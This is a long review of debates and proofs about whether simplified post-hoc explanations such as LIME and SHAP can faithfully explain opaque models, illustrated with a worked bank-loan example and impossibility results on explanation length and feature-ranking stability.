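This reply doesn't answer another of Rudin's arguments, because that argument concerns cases in which the two models agree. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, she points out that two models can produce the same outputs from different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. A rule based on race could then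 imitate the program fairly well but give a defendant the wrong reason for its prediction. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

Her advice to use interpretable models also requires that an accurate one exist. Three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does. In a project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The researchers gained more by interpreting their results and correcting faults in the data.

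Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, set out the abstract argument that intelligible models are a subset of all models, so the best of them can at most equal the best model overall. This seems to count against intelligible models, but it leaves open that the best intelligible model is as good as any other. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that people have strong reason to use an interpretable model wherever it performs comparably. He adds that many developers see a real advantage for neural networks in tasks such as image recognition and translation. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as a bank's records.

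### Explanations that cover only part of a model

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong depends on the premise that an explanation has to reproduce the model's whole input-output function. Many explanations don't do this. A counterfactual such as "With one missed payment instead of two, we would have approved you" covers only two applications, the actual one and the hypothetical one. "Marital status has no effect on the network's output" covers every possible applicant, and an engineer could prove it if all the weights attached to that feature were zero. Both statements can be exactly true, though neither could replace the network.

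Reproducing the whole function would not guarantee faithfulness either. Zhou and Danks imagine a system that takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, and outputs *x*² − *y*². One program might square both numbers and subtract, while another might multiply *x* + *y* by *x* − *y*. Given 5 and 3, the first computes 25 − 9 and the second computes 8 × 2, and both output 16. Someone who knows the formula can predict every output without knowing which program is running. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would make the black box unnecessary for decisions, but could still misdescribe how it works.

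However, explanations of limited scope can leave out the reasons for a model's decision. Rudin gives the example of a photograph that a network labeled as a Siberian husky. The saliency map for that label highlights nearly the same pixels as the map for "transverse flute". Each map may correctly show which pixels affected the network's output, but neither explains why the network labeled the photograph as a husky. An explanation that is both short and broad usually contains some error, and proofs show that this is unavoidable for certain kinds of model.

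### The defense from idealization

Fleisher restates the case against post-hoc explanations as an argument with three premises:

1. The explanation model computes a different function from the black box.
2. It reproduces the black box's outputs imperfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these properties probably does not give people a significant degree of understanding.

If all three premises are true, post-hoc explanations give people little understanding. Fleisher calls this argument the rationalization objection. He accepts the first two premises and rejects the third.

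His counterexample is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates a gas's pressure (*P*), volume (*V*) and temperature (*T*) to the amount of gas (*n*), with *R* as a constant. The law treats molecules as though they took up almost no space and never attracted one another, which isn't true of any real molecules. The van der Waals equation accounts for their interactions and is accurate in more conditions, but the simpler law still helps a student understand why heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside it. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations.

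Fleisher argues that LIME idealizes in the same way. To explain why the bank's network refused an application, LIME makes many copies of the application with changes to details such as income or debt. It runs the network on each copy and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The bank then shows the applicant the features with the largest weights in the linear model.

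According to Fleisher, the result has three marks of a good idealization. It is simple enough for people to grasp. It flags unimportant features by setting their influence to zero, as the ideal gas law does with attraction between molecules. It also isolates one pattern by ignoring others that are real. Biologists do this when they study why vampire bats feed hungry neighbors. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which is far from true, but it lets them see how bats benefit over time when favors are returned. LIME similarly ignores large changes to an application because applicants are more likely to make small ones.

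These marks prove little on their own, since anyone can invent a simple, false model. Fleisher therefore also requires an explanation model to fit the evidence and predict well. In one of his examples, a classifier seemed good at telling wolves from huskies until LIME showed that it relied on snow in the background. LIME's linear model misrepresented how the classifier worked, but the developers still learned something true and important from it.

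One may ask how anyone can know that an idealized account is right about a model nobody understands. Fleisher replies that scientists also know bat evolution and the climate only through models, and trust these models to the extent that they fit the evidence. Engineers are in a better position than biologists, because they can run a network on any input. Fleisher concedes that engineers often have little to be confident about so far. LIME and SHAP, another feature-attribution method, may disagree about which features mattered most, and successful uses may be rare. He claims only that there is no objection in principle to such methods.

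Fleisher also limits what a lender may simplify. If a lender tells an applicant that her income was too low, her income must have driven the decision. The lender may simplify how income affected the result but may not invent the effect. By this standard, his defense does not cover the bank's letter about missed payments.

### When simplification misleads

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, also compared post-hoc explanations with scientific models, but drew a more pessimistic conclusion. Newton's physics is accurate enough for everyday engineering but not for high-precision work at very large or very small scales. Experts can use it safely because they know this. Someone given a simplified model of a network likewise needs to know where that model is accurate, where it fails and where its behavior is uncertain. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that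 researchers generally avoided working this out.

They describe a three-way trade-off between how simple the explanation is, how many cases it covers and how accurate it is. Suppose the network adds 1 point to an applicant's score for each $1,000 of debt she repays, but only up to $5,000. A linear explanation fitted near her current debt would give a rate of 1 point per $1,000. If she needs 8 more points, she may repay $8,000 and gain only 5. The explanation was accurate for repayments up to $5,000, but it didn't include that limit.

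Features can also depend on one another. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a person identifying an insect. She thinks it is a bee if she is told that it has six legs and four wings. She won't change her mind if she hears that it has three wings, since it may have lost one, but with two wings she may decide it is a fly. She will accept that it is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. A single weight for the number of wings can't represent all of these judgments.

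Fleisher thinks Mittelstadt and colleagues are wrong to doubt that such models can provide understanding. But their warning is largely about the people who read the explanations, and his examples do not answer it. The developer who discovered that the model relied on snow could investigate further, whereas a refused applicant may have only a bar chart to go on.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that science needs idealizations and asks how to tell a successful one from a deceptive one. Her example of a failure is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the health institute RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometers, while nitrogen from farms traveled much farther. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped. The ideal gas law succeeds because what it distorts hardly affects the result, at least at low pressure and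 high temperature.

Sullivan's test has four stages. Researchers identify the purpose of an explanation, choose a kind of idealization that suits it, check the explanation against a precise rule, and find out whether readers understand its purpose and limits.

She offers several rules. Let *b* be the black box and *e* the explanation model. One rule requires perfect fidelity, meaning that *e*(*x*) = *b*(*x*) for every input *x*. Another requires that the black box's decision stay the same when researchers remove any group of features *Y* that the explanation treats as irrelevant from the full set *X*, so that *b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*). If the bank's explanation mentions only missed payments, the bank would remove the ZIP code and run the network again. If the network now approves the loan, the explanation fails. This rule can catch a wrong reason that the fidelity rule misses, but it is awkward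 to apply because engineers have to replace the missing ZIP code with something.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP probably fail. In one comparison, even the best method only approached 85 percent agreement with the black box. She knows of no experiment that tests the removal rule directly, and she infers failure partly from attacks in which researchers got LIME and SHAP to hide the most important feature. These attacks show that the methods can fail badly, but they don't show how often this happens with a model that nobody has rigged.

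Sullivan's point about purpose applies more directly to the loan applicant. If the bank truthfully tells the applicant that repaying $5,000 of debt would get her the loan, this may hide that her ZIP code counted most. Sullivan accepts such an omission if the bank makes clear that it is giving advice and not explaining its decision. The advice must also be right about what would happen if the applicant followed it. If she repays the debt from her savings, and the network counts savings too, she may still not get the loan.

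An explanation can fail this test even when nobody means to deceive. In *When Explanations Deceive*, Tekkesinoglu (2026) traces deceptive explanations to technical limitations, readers' biases and organizations' priorities, as well as to malice.

As one remedy, Sullivan considers using several imperfect explanations together, as chemists use two incompatible models of molecular bonds. Attacks designed for LIME did not work against SHAP, for instance. But researchers would need a rule for weighing explanations that conflict, and several explanations can overload readers. She thinks the approach may be useful only to engineers who audit models.

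### Explanations for a particular reader and purpose

Philosophers have traditionally held that an explanation must be true. Páez thinks nobody can meet this requirement for an opaque network, so he would aim instead for understanding, which tolerates some falsehood. A subway map, for example, distorts the distances between stations and the positions of tunnels so that passengers can read it, but it still has to show the right number of lines, stations and intersections.

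Páez requires that a simplified model be "as faithful to the original model as possible" and that explainers fully disclose its limitations. Once these conditions are met, he balances faithfulness against how well the intended users can understand the model. The conditions would meet much of Mittelstadt and colleagues' concern, though they want researchers to move away from simplified models and Páez wants researchers to adopt them.

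The philosopher Duncan Pritchard offers a case that seems to count against Páez. A man who believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring, clearly does not understand why it burned down. Páez responds with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. The theory is strictly false, but she can still understand the collapse. Both judgments seem right, because the engineer can identify the part that failed even though her theory of forces is slightly inaccurate, while the homeowner is wrong about the cause. An applicant who wrongly blames her missed payments makes the same mistake as the homeowner.

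In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) define a model as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences its purpose requires. They discuss a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness within a year. It was 88 percent accurate on new data, and its developers said it had good interpretability. On Nyrup and Robinson's definition, that claim is incomplete until the developers specify the audience and the purpose. A list of the most predictive features might help a neuroscientist plan an experiment without helping a family decide about life support.

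Truth still matters on this account because false information tends to produce bad inferences. The applicant who spent two years repairing her payment record, for example, reasoned sensibly from a false letter. It is less clear whose purpose should count. The bank may want fewer complaints, the applicant wants a loan, and a regulator wants to check for discrimination. Nyrup and Robinson present their framework as a way to make such disagreements visible, which does not by itself resolve them.

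Zhou and Danks group the many possible purposes into three main kinds of intelligibility. People affected by a decision need to know which changes to the input would have altered it. Users, such as loan officers, need to know what the model does and when it works. Engineers need to know the model's internal processes because they may have to change them. Zhou and Danks think that what affected people need to know does not have to correspond directly to how the model operates.

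Páez disagrees, arguing that people who just change the inputs and watch the outputs learn only weak generalizations, and that genuine what-if reasoning requires some knowledge of how the model works. Who is right depends on the question. The bank can rerun the network to find out whether it would have approved the applicant if she had missed one payment. But if she asks how to manage her money over the next two years, there are too many combinations to try, and answering her requires a broader understanding of the model.

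Giving each audience a separate explanation can hide conflicts between them. *Explanation for Whom?* (2026) describes a developer and a regulator who read the same feature-attribution chart and still disagree about whether it explains anything. It proposes a single record that answers several people's questions about a decision and keeps the differences visible. The applicant could then see both the advice to repay $5,000 and the regulator's finding that her ZIP code counted most. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) also rejects a choice between the two standards, because explanations that serve only one predictably do badly on the other.

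### Whether people should ask for interpretability at all

Maya Krishnan argues that interpretability is often only a means to ends people could pursue directly. Her objection applies to both sides of this dispute. If she is right, it matters less whether a simplified explanation is faithful. Zhou and Danks similarly say that someone who can achieve all her goals with a black box has little reason to demand a change.

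Nyrup and Robinson describe a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians who used it were not interested in an interpretation of what had caused a patient's sepsis, since the treatment would be the same. But they wanted to know what data the tool used, how its makers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. This supports Krishnan if interpretability means an account of each prediction. But on Nyrup and Robinson's broader definition, the clinicians were asking for an explanation, so the disagreement is partly about definitions.

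Krishnan's argument is least persuasive when people have a right to reasons. Fleisher holds that someone who is refused a loan, or who loses a job or her freedom, is owed a justification that is true of the decision and that she can understand. Krishnan could reply that the bank can justify its lending policy without describing the network's arithmetic. But the bank would still have to know that the network applies the policy it defends. Showing that it refuses different groups at equal rates would not explain why it refused this applicant.

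### What a faithful explanation reveals about the world

Scientists often explain a model in order to learn about the thing it predicts. For example, they may train a network to detect a disease, confirm that it predicts well and use a faithful method to find out which features it relies on. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this does not show that the features are part of how the disease works, however good the model and the explanation are. Reliability tests compare predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model, so neither checks whether the model works in the way the disease does.

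One of their cases concerns networks that detected a viral respiratory infection in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted some areas outside the lungs, including the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. The maps accurately showed what the networks were using. When researchers swapped a marker between a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers helped to predict the diagnosis. At new hospitals, where the markers no longer helped, the networks lost about half their performance.

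Data from other hospitals exposed that mistake, but might not expose every mistake like it. Suppose radiographers everywhere position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A model that relies on positioning and a model that relies on diseased tissue would make the same predictions on every available image and get the same test scores. Researchers could tell the models apart with an image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, but they would have to suspect positioning already to know to make that image. Even a model that is right about every possible input may work differently from nature, just as two programs can compute *x*² − *y*² in different ways.

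One reply is that scientists could build causal assumptions into the model, so that it must share the structure of what it predicts. Oh and Jin answer that this structure would come from the scientists' assumptions, not from the explanation. Like Lipton, they accept that an explanation can suggest hypotheses, provided scientists have other theory or evidence to compare it with.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that people can trust science based on opaque AI without full transparency, because even science done entirely by humans involves some uncertainty. This is compatible with Oh and Jin's position, since they ask for a different kind of evidence, not certainty.

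Their argument is about opaque models, but it also applies to interpretable ones. A doctor who can read every weight in a point score knows exactly what the score depends on, but not what causes the disease. Rudin's advice would not solve this problem. The problem matters less to the loan applicant, who wants to understand the bank's model, not why people default.

### A surrogate that must match every observation

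Rudin assumed that an explanation that matched a model on every input would replace the model. But in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) propose a surrogate that only has to match the model on every input checked so far. They borrow the idea from constructive empiricism, which van Fraassen defended in *The Scientific Image*. On this view, a scientific theory must fit everything people have observed, but it need not be true about what nobody can observe. Scientists who accept a theory also commit to revising it if a new observation conflicts with it.

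For an AI model, the observations are mainly recorded inputs and outputs. Müller and colleagues allow no known mismatch, so a surrogate with 95 percent fidelity on these records would fail their standard. They do not require the surrogate to predict future cases correctly, but the people who maintain it must update it when it is wrong and document how they update it.

To show that this is possible, they trained a network to predict the age group of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from seven measurements. For each animal, their algorithm uses LIME to choose up to three important measurements. It then groups animals into boxes, ranges of those measurements within which the network has always given the same answer. When a new animal does not fit, the algorithm changes the boxes or adds one. After 4,177 animals and 187 updates, it had 20 boxes. If the network had given different answers for two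 animals that were the same on all the chosen measurements, the algorithm would have allowed a fourth measurement, giving up some simplicity to keep matching the network's answers.

A good explanation must do more than match every observation. A list of all 4,177 animals with the network's answers would match them all but explain almost nothing. The surrogate is more useful because it replaces this list with 20 boxes. Müller and colleagues treat simplicity as a practical virtue, but give priority to matching the observations when the two conflict.

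The match does not establish faithfulness either. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that several surrogates can fit the same observations using different logic. They include LIME's scores among the observations to narrow the choice, but this helps with faithfulness only if the scores describe the network accurately. They do not claim to have found the network's real reasoning. That modesty may suit theories about things nobody can observe, but it is less satisfying for a neural network. Engineers can inspect and alter the network's internal units, even though its computation is hard to understand.

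### What argument alone can settle

Philosophical argument can show that an explanation containing an error may still be useful, and that one matching the model's outputs may still give the wrong reasons. It can also show that the errors that matter most are about what the reader wants to know or act on. Rudin and Fleisher disagree about post-hoc explanation in general, but neither could defend telling applicants they were refused for missed payments when the refusal was based on their ZIP code.

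Much of their remaining disagreement is factual. Researchers would need evidence to determine how often LIME misses the decisive feature in an ordinary model, whether applicants take any notice of a stated limitation, and whether a particular bank could switch to an interpretable model without losing accuracy. Even with those answers, the bank might still face a moral choice. If the interpretable model made slightly more mistakes, the bank would have to decide whether giving every refused applicant the true reason justified denying loans to more people who would have repaid them.

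## What can be proved about simplicity and faithfulness

Some of the disagreement about simplified explanations is mathematical. Given a measure of simplicity and a measure of error, one can prove how much error a simple explanation must contain. How well such a proof applies to real explanations depends on whether the two measures capture what readers care about.

### The formula behind LIME

LIME, the method that explains one decision by fitting a small linear model around it, relies on a choice of this kind. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, defined the explanation of a case *x* as

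ξ(*x*) = the *g* in *G* that minimizes *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *x* is the case to explain, such as one loan application, and ξ(*x*) is the explanation that LIME returns for it.
- *f* is the model that made the decision.
- *g* is a candidate explanation from *G*, a family of simple models such as linear models or decision trees.
- π gives every other possible input a weight, which is larger the closer that input is to *x*.
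- *L* is the disagreement between *g* and *f*, with disagreements near *x* counting most.
- Ω(*g*) is the complexity of *g*, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features in a linear model.

The formula adds an epistemic term, *L*, which measures how much the explanation disagrees with the model, to a pragmatic term, Ω, which measures the explanation's complexity. A more complex explanation is better by this measure only if it reduces *L* by more than it increases Ω.

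LIME estimates *L* from its altered copies of the case, such as a text with some words deleted or an image with some patches grayed out. It squares the difference between the outputs of *f* and *g* on each copy, multiplies the result by the copy's weight, and adds up the results for all the copies. Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for an explanation with up to *K* features and to infinity for one with more, so LIME never chooses an explanation with more than *K*. The model itself doesn't determine the right value of *K*. They used 10 for an image classifier and suggested that *K* could vary with how much a user can handle.

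Some models have no good explanation in the chosen family. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the color of the whole picture, which no list of patches can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed using the altered copies to estimate how much the explanation still disagrees with the model, and showing that estimate to the user.

### A loan rule small enough to check by hand

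Suppose a bank's model approves a loan when debt is low and either income is high or the credit history is long. Each of these three facts has two possible values, so there are eight types of applicant, which we assume are equally common. The model approves three types (low-debt applicants with a high income, a long history, or both) and refuses the other five.

The bank wants to show applicants a rule. "Never approve" has no conditions and matches the model on 5 of the 8 types. "Approve if debt is low" has one condition and matches on 7. No rule with two conditions matches on more than 7. For example, "Approve if debt is low and income is high" is wrong about low-debt applicants with a low income and a long history. The full rule has three conditions and matches on all 8.

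If each type has a weight of 1/8 in the formula, *L* is the share of types on which the rule and the model disagree. A penalty of λ for each condition replaces a cap. The best rule has the lowest sum of *L* and these penalties.

| Rule | Conditions | Disagreement | Total if λ = 0.05 | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never approve | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | **0.375** |
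| Approve if debt is low | 1 | 0.125 | 0.175 | **0.225** | 0.425 |
| Full rule | 3 | 0 | **0.15** | 0.3 | 0.9 |

"Approve if debt is low" beats "never approve" when 0.125 + λ < 0.375, that is, when λ < 0.25. It beats the full rule when 0.125 + λ < 3λ, that is, when λ > 0.0625. Between these values, the formula selects "approve if debt is low", which is wrong about one applicant in eight, even though an exact rule exists. Choosing λ = 0.1 means deciding that a condition is worth adding only if it corrects the rule for more than a tenth of applicants.

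All of the error falls on low-debt applicants who have neither a high income nor a long history. A woman in this group who has just been refused reads that the bank approves people with low debt, though she knows that her own debt is low. Subhash and colleagues use the term homogeneity for whether a property such as fidelity is the same across groups of people. Here fidelity is 87.5 percent overall, but 100 percent for seven types of applicant and zero for the eighth. If the eighth type consists mostly of young people and recent immigrants, who have had little time to build a credit history, the explanation is worse for them than for other applicants.

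The formula does not correct for this. If only 1 applicant in 100 belonged to the eighth type, the short rule would score better than the full one whenever λ was above 0.005. The smaller the group, the lower the λ at which the formula favors an explanation that is wrong about everyone in it.

### Explaining fewer cases at a time

The bank can do better by writing a separate rule for each group. For the four low-debt types, "approve if income is high or the history is long" is exactly right and uses two conditions. For the four high-debt types, "never approve" is exactly right and uses no conditions. The woman needs only the low-debt rule, which gives her the true reason for her refusal.

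The debt condition remains, but it now defines whom the rule covers. If the bank doesn't mention this, an applicant with high debt and a high income will expect a loan. But an applicant who knows her debt is low can ignore the condition, so the narrower rule is easier for her to use.

Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, use "coverage" to mean the size of the region an explanation applies to. Like Mittelstadt and colleagues, they describe a three-way relation among complexity, fidelity and coverage. In a smaller region, a surrogate can match the model better at the same complexity, or equally well at a lower complexity. In one test, they trained a neural network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, drew circles of different sizes around one point and fitted a linear surrogate inside each circle. Fidelity generally rose as the circles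 shrank. On a diabetes dataset, surrogates for smaller regions also tended to use fewer features and be more accurate.

The weight of one of the two features also changed sign, from positive in the widest circle to negative in the smaller ones. A reader who saw only one of these surrogates and did not know how large its region was could draw the wrong conclusion about the feature. Poyiadzi and colleagues therefore recommend looking at a range of sizes instead of fixing one in advance.

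They also note that a simple and accurate explanation of a very small region would probably not be very useful. In the extreme case, "we refused you" is perfectly accurate for a region containing one application, but the applicant already knows that.

### Measuring simplicity by the length of a program

Counting conditions works for short rules, but it can't compare a rule with a neural network. A more general measure is the Kolmogorov complexity of a function *f*, written *K*(*f*), which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes *f*. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into another. No procedure can calculate *K* for every function, but theorists can still prove things about it.

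Suppose a model takes 30 yes-or-no facts about an applicant instead of three. There are then about a billion types of applicant, so a table of the model's decisions would take about a billion bits. If the model follows the loan rule above and ignores the other 27 facts, a one-line program can replace the table, so *K* is small. If coin tosses had decided the entries, almost certainly no program would be much shorter than the table. *K* therefore depends on how much pattern the model's decisions have, not on how many weights it has. A network with millions of weights that computed the loan rule would have a low *K*, and a short explanation could reproduce all its decisions.

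Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a function *g* that imitates the model *f*, and counts it as simple enough for people if its complexity, *K*(*g*), is below some limit. The central theorem is that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. This is because if *g* gave the same output as *f* on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *f* could not be more complex than *g*. The proof is sound, and the theorem expresses mathematically Rudin's argument that a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary.

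However, a difference on one input may be very small. In the example with 30 facts, it could affect one type of applicant in a billion. Rao also proves that the largest error must be at least the smallest possible distance between a right output and a wrong one. For a model that only approves or refuses, this adds nothing to the finding that at least one decision is wrong. For a credit score that can take any value, a wrong score can be arbitrarily close to the right one, so the bound is zero.

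### When a simpler explanation has no average error

Rao makes the stronger claim that a simpler explanation always has an average error above zero, where each input is weighted by how often it occurs. For a model with a finite list of possible inputs, this is true if every input has some chance of occurring, but it can fail if some inputs can never occur.

Suppose a bank's network gives every adult the decision the loan rule prescribes. It also produces outputs for people under 18, who cannot apply, and those outputs follow no pattern. The network is complex because any program that computes it must reproduce the patternless outputs. The loan rule is much simpler, but it matches the network's decision for everyone who will ever apply, so its average error is zero.

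Rao's proof mishandles inputs with probability zero. It replaces the model with a simplified version that agrees with it on every input that can occur. Rao then argues that this version, plus corrections for the remaining inputs, would describe the original model more briefly than its shortest program, which is impossible. But the corrections may be as long as the patternless part, so there is no contradiction.

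This exception matters in practice because a network computes an output for every input, even an impossible one such as a 19-year-old with a 40-year credit history. An explanation that ignores such cases can be simpler without misleading any real applicant.

### How large the error has to be

For some models, any simple explanation will often be wrong. Rao considers a model whose yes-or-no answers come from coin tosses. Any explanation of this model shorter than about 18 percent of the full table of answers will be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This would include anything a bank could reasonably send to an applicant. Rao claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which is too strong. A program that lists the right answers for three quarters of the inputs and answers "no" to the rest would be about a quarter shorter than the table, but wrong on only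 about an eighth of the inputs. But models trained on real records can predict new cases only because the records contain patterns, so results about coin tosses may not apply to them.

For models whose output changes smoothly, Rao calculates an explanation length that is always enough to keep the error within a given tolerance. The explanation divides the range of each feature into intervals and gives one output for each combination. With ten intervals per feature, three features make 1,000 combinations and ten features make 10 billion. Some smooth models need far less. For example, ten weights and a constant exactly describe a linear model with ten features. This model is also a counterexample to Rao's matching lower bound, which is supposed to hold for every smooth model.

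Rao concludes that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error all at once. This would follow only if the error grew as models became more complex than people can grasp. But the bound in the proof depends only on the distance between outputs, so it doesn't grow with the model's complexity. The theorems show that there will be some error, but not that it will be large enough to matter.

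### Why a good model may have no short, complete explanation

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. The result also applies to systems such as chatbots, which choose their outputs partly at random.

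Suzuki and Wang give each condition a mathematical form. The environment is complex if *C*(*y* | *x*), the length of the shortest program that computes the right output *y* from the input *x*, is large. The AI performs well if it gives the right output a high probability *Q*(*y* | *x*), which makes −log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*) small. An explanation *e* is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every output to any desired precision. For interpretability, they require only that the explanation be short. A short explanation may still be unclear, but a long enough one is certain to be unreadable, so they only need to rule out short ones.

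Apart from a constant and a term that grows very slowly with the length of *e*, the inequality is

−log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*) + length of *e* in bits ≥ *C*(*y* | *x*)

The proof turns the explanation into a program. If *e* is completely faithful, a computer can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output. It can then lay the outputs end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. Any output can be identified by a place within its stretch, and longer stretches take fewer binary digits to locate. An output with a probability of 1/8 needs about three digits, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 needs about ten, plus a few extra in each case. The explanation, these digits and a fixed decoding program are together enough to print the right output, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest program that prints it.

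Suppose the shortest program for the right reply to a question is 10,000 bits long, and the model gives that reply a probability of 1 in 2³⁰⁰⁰. Given the model's probabilities, a code of about 3,000 bits picks out the reply, so a completely faithful explanation has to supply the other 7,000 or so, which is about 1,000 characters of plain text. If the model gave the reply a higher probability, the code would be shorter and the explanation would have to be longer.

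A thousand characters is only a long paragraph. For a single input, the inequality can never require an explanation much longer than the output, because a program can simply contain the output and print it. A choice between "approve" and "refuse" takes one bit, so the theorem places almost no limit on how short an explanation of a single loan decision can be.

The limit is more serious for an explanation of the whole model. Suzuki and Wang note that such an explanation must be at least about as long as the explanation for any one input. One can extend this argument by treating a million questions as a single input and their answers as a single output. If the answers are unrelated facts that take 20 bits each, and the model knows nearly all of them, a completely faithful explanation must contain about 20 million bits, or around 600,000 words.

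Suzuki and Wang also compare the size of models with how much a person can read. Someone who read day and night would read about 4 billion bits of text in a year. A small language model with 7 billion weights of 8 bits each contains 56 billion bits. The list of weights is a completely faithful explanation, but it would take about 14 years to read. The inequality depends on the complexity of the right answers, not on the number of weights, so it does not show that every faithful explanation must be nearly that long.

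A complex environment can still have a short explanation. No program much shorter than 1,000 bits can produce a typical sequence of 1,000 coin tosses. But the best possible model gives each sequence a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so encoding a sequence with the model's probabilities also takes 1,000 bits. "The outputs are tosses of a fair coin" is then a short and completely faithful explanation. The four conditions conflict only when the model can predict outputs that have no short description.

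Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behavior that matter for its use. Such partial explanations can still be exactly true under their theorem. The theorem does not establish how much error an approximate explanation must contain, which they suggest studying in future work.

### Program length is not human understanding

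A short program can be hard to understand. Suppose a bank takes an applicant's account number, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. The bank repeats this and approves the loan if the number reaches 1 in fewer than 50 steps. Anyone could carry out the procedure, but they wouldn't learn from it what kind of applicant gets a loan. Similarly, a compressed file is shorter than the document it encodes, but nobody can read it.

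A function with a long program can also be easy to understand if readers already know most of what the program contains. A computer may need a list of every ZIP code in Ohio to apply the rule "approve anyone who lives in Ohio," but most Americans understand the rule at once. In Suzuki and Wang's inequality, such background knowledge would belong to the fixed program that interprets explanations, and the more of it that program contains, the shorter the explanation can be.

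Subhash and colleagues found a similar gap in the wider literature. They define the complexity of an explanation as the mental effort needed to understand it, but the formulas in the papers they surveyed measure some kind of size. Rao lists finding measures closer to human thinking as an open problem.

An explanation can also contain errors and still serve its purpose, as when LIME revealed that the classifier relied on snow. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar fault in a model that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism classes, although it classified 94 percent of new posts correctly. The words LIME highlighted for one post included "Posting," "Host" and "Re," which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

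### Ranking features that overlap

Another impossibility proof does not depend on length. Many explanations rank features by importance, for instance by their average SHAP scores. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. A faithful ranking follows the order of the model's own importance scores. A stable ranking stays the same when engineers retrain the model. A complete ranking has no ties.

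One of their examples is a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. These features overlap, so a model may predict about equally well by relying mostly on either one. Suppose the bank trains the model twice on the same data, changing only the random choices in training, and the first model scores income higher while the second scores the debt ratio higher. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models. If income is on top, the ranking reverses the second model's scores and so is not faithful to that model. Putting the debt ratio on top would make it unfaithful to the first model.

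The proof requires only that two versions of the model put the features in opposite orders. Correlation makes this more likely but does not guarantee it. If income came out ahead every time, a single ranking could meet all three demands. Caraker and colleagues mention other ways to make this possible, such as a training procedure that always produces the same model or one with a built-in preference for certain features. They calculate that when two features are equally useful, their order differs between two training runs half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

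How uneven the scores become depends on the type of model. Gradient boosting builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The feature the first tree uses therefore absorbs most of the information that the two features share. In theory, its score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is the correlation between the features, or 5.26 times when ρ is 0.9. In simulations, the ratio was only 1.99 for trees with a single question and 1.30 for trees three questions deep, and Caraker and colleagues treat the formula as a rough guide. A random forest trains its trees independently, so its scores become more equal as the number of trees grows.

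Their definition of faithfulness requires a ranking to put income above the debt ratio whenever the model's scores do. A tie is therefore unfaithful, so faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness. But their proposed solution allows ties, which makes sense only if a ranking is faithful as long as it never reverses the model's order. Under this weaker definition, the contradiction depends on all three demands. Under either definition, the ranking is faithful only to the importance scores, which may misrepresent how the model works.

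Completeness is the most clearly pragmatic of the three demands, because readers often want the single most important reason. Faithfulness and stability are factual questions, the first about what one model has learned and the second about what models of this kind tend to learn from the data. Stability also has practical consequences. An applicant who spends a year paying off debt may gain little if the bank has meanwhile retrained its model and the new version relies mainly on income.

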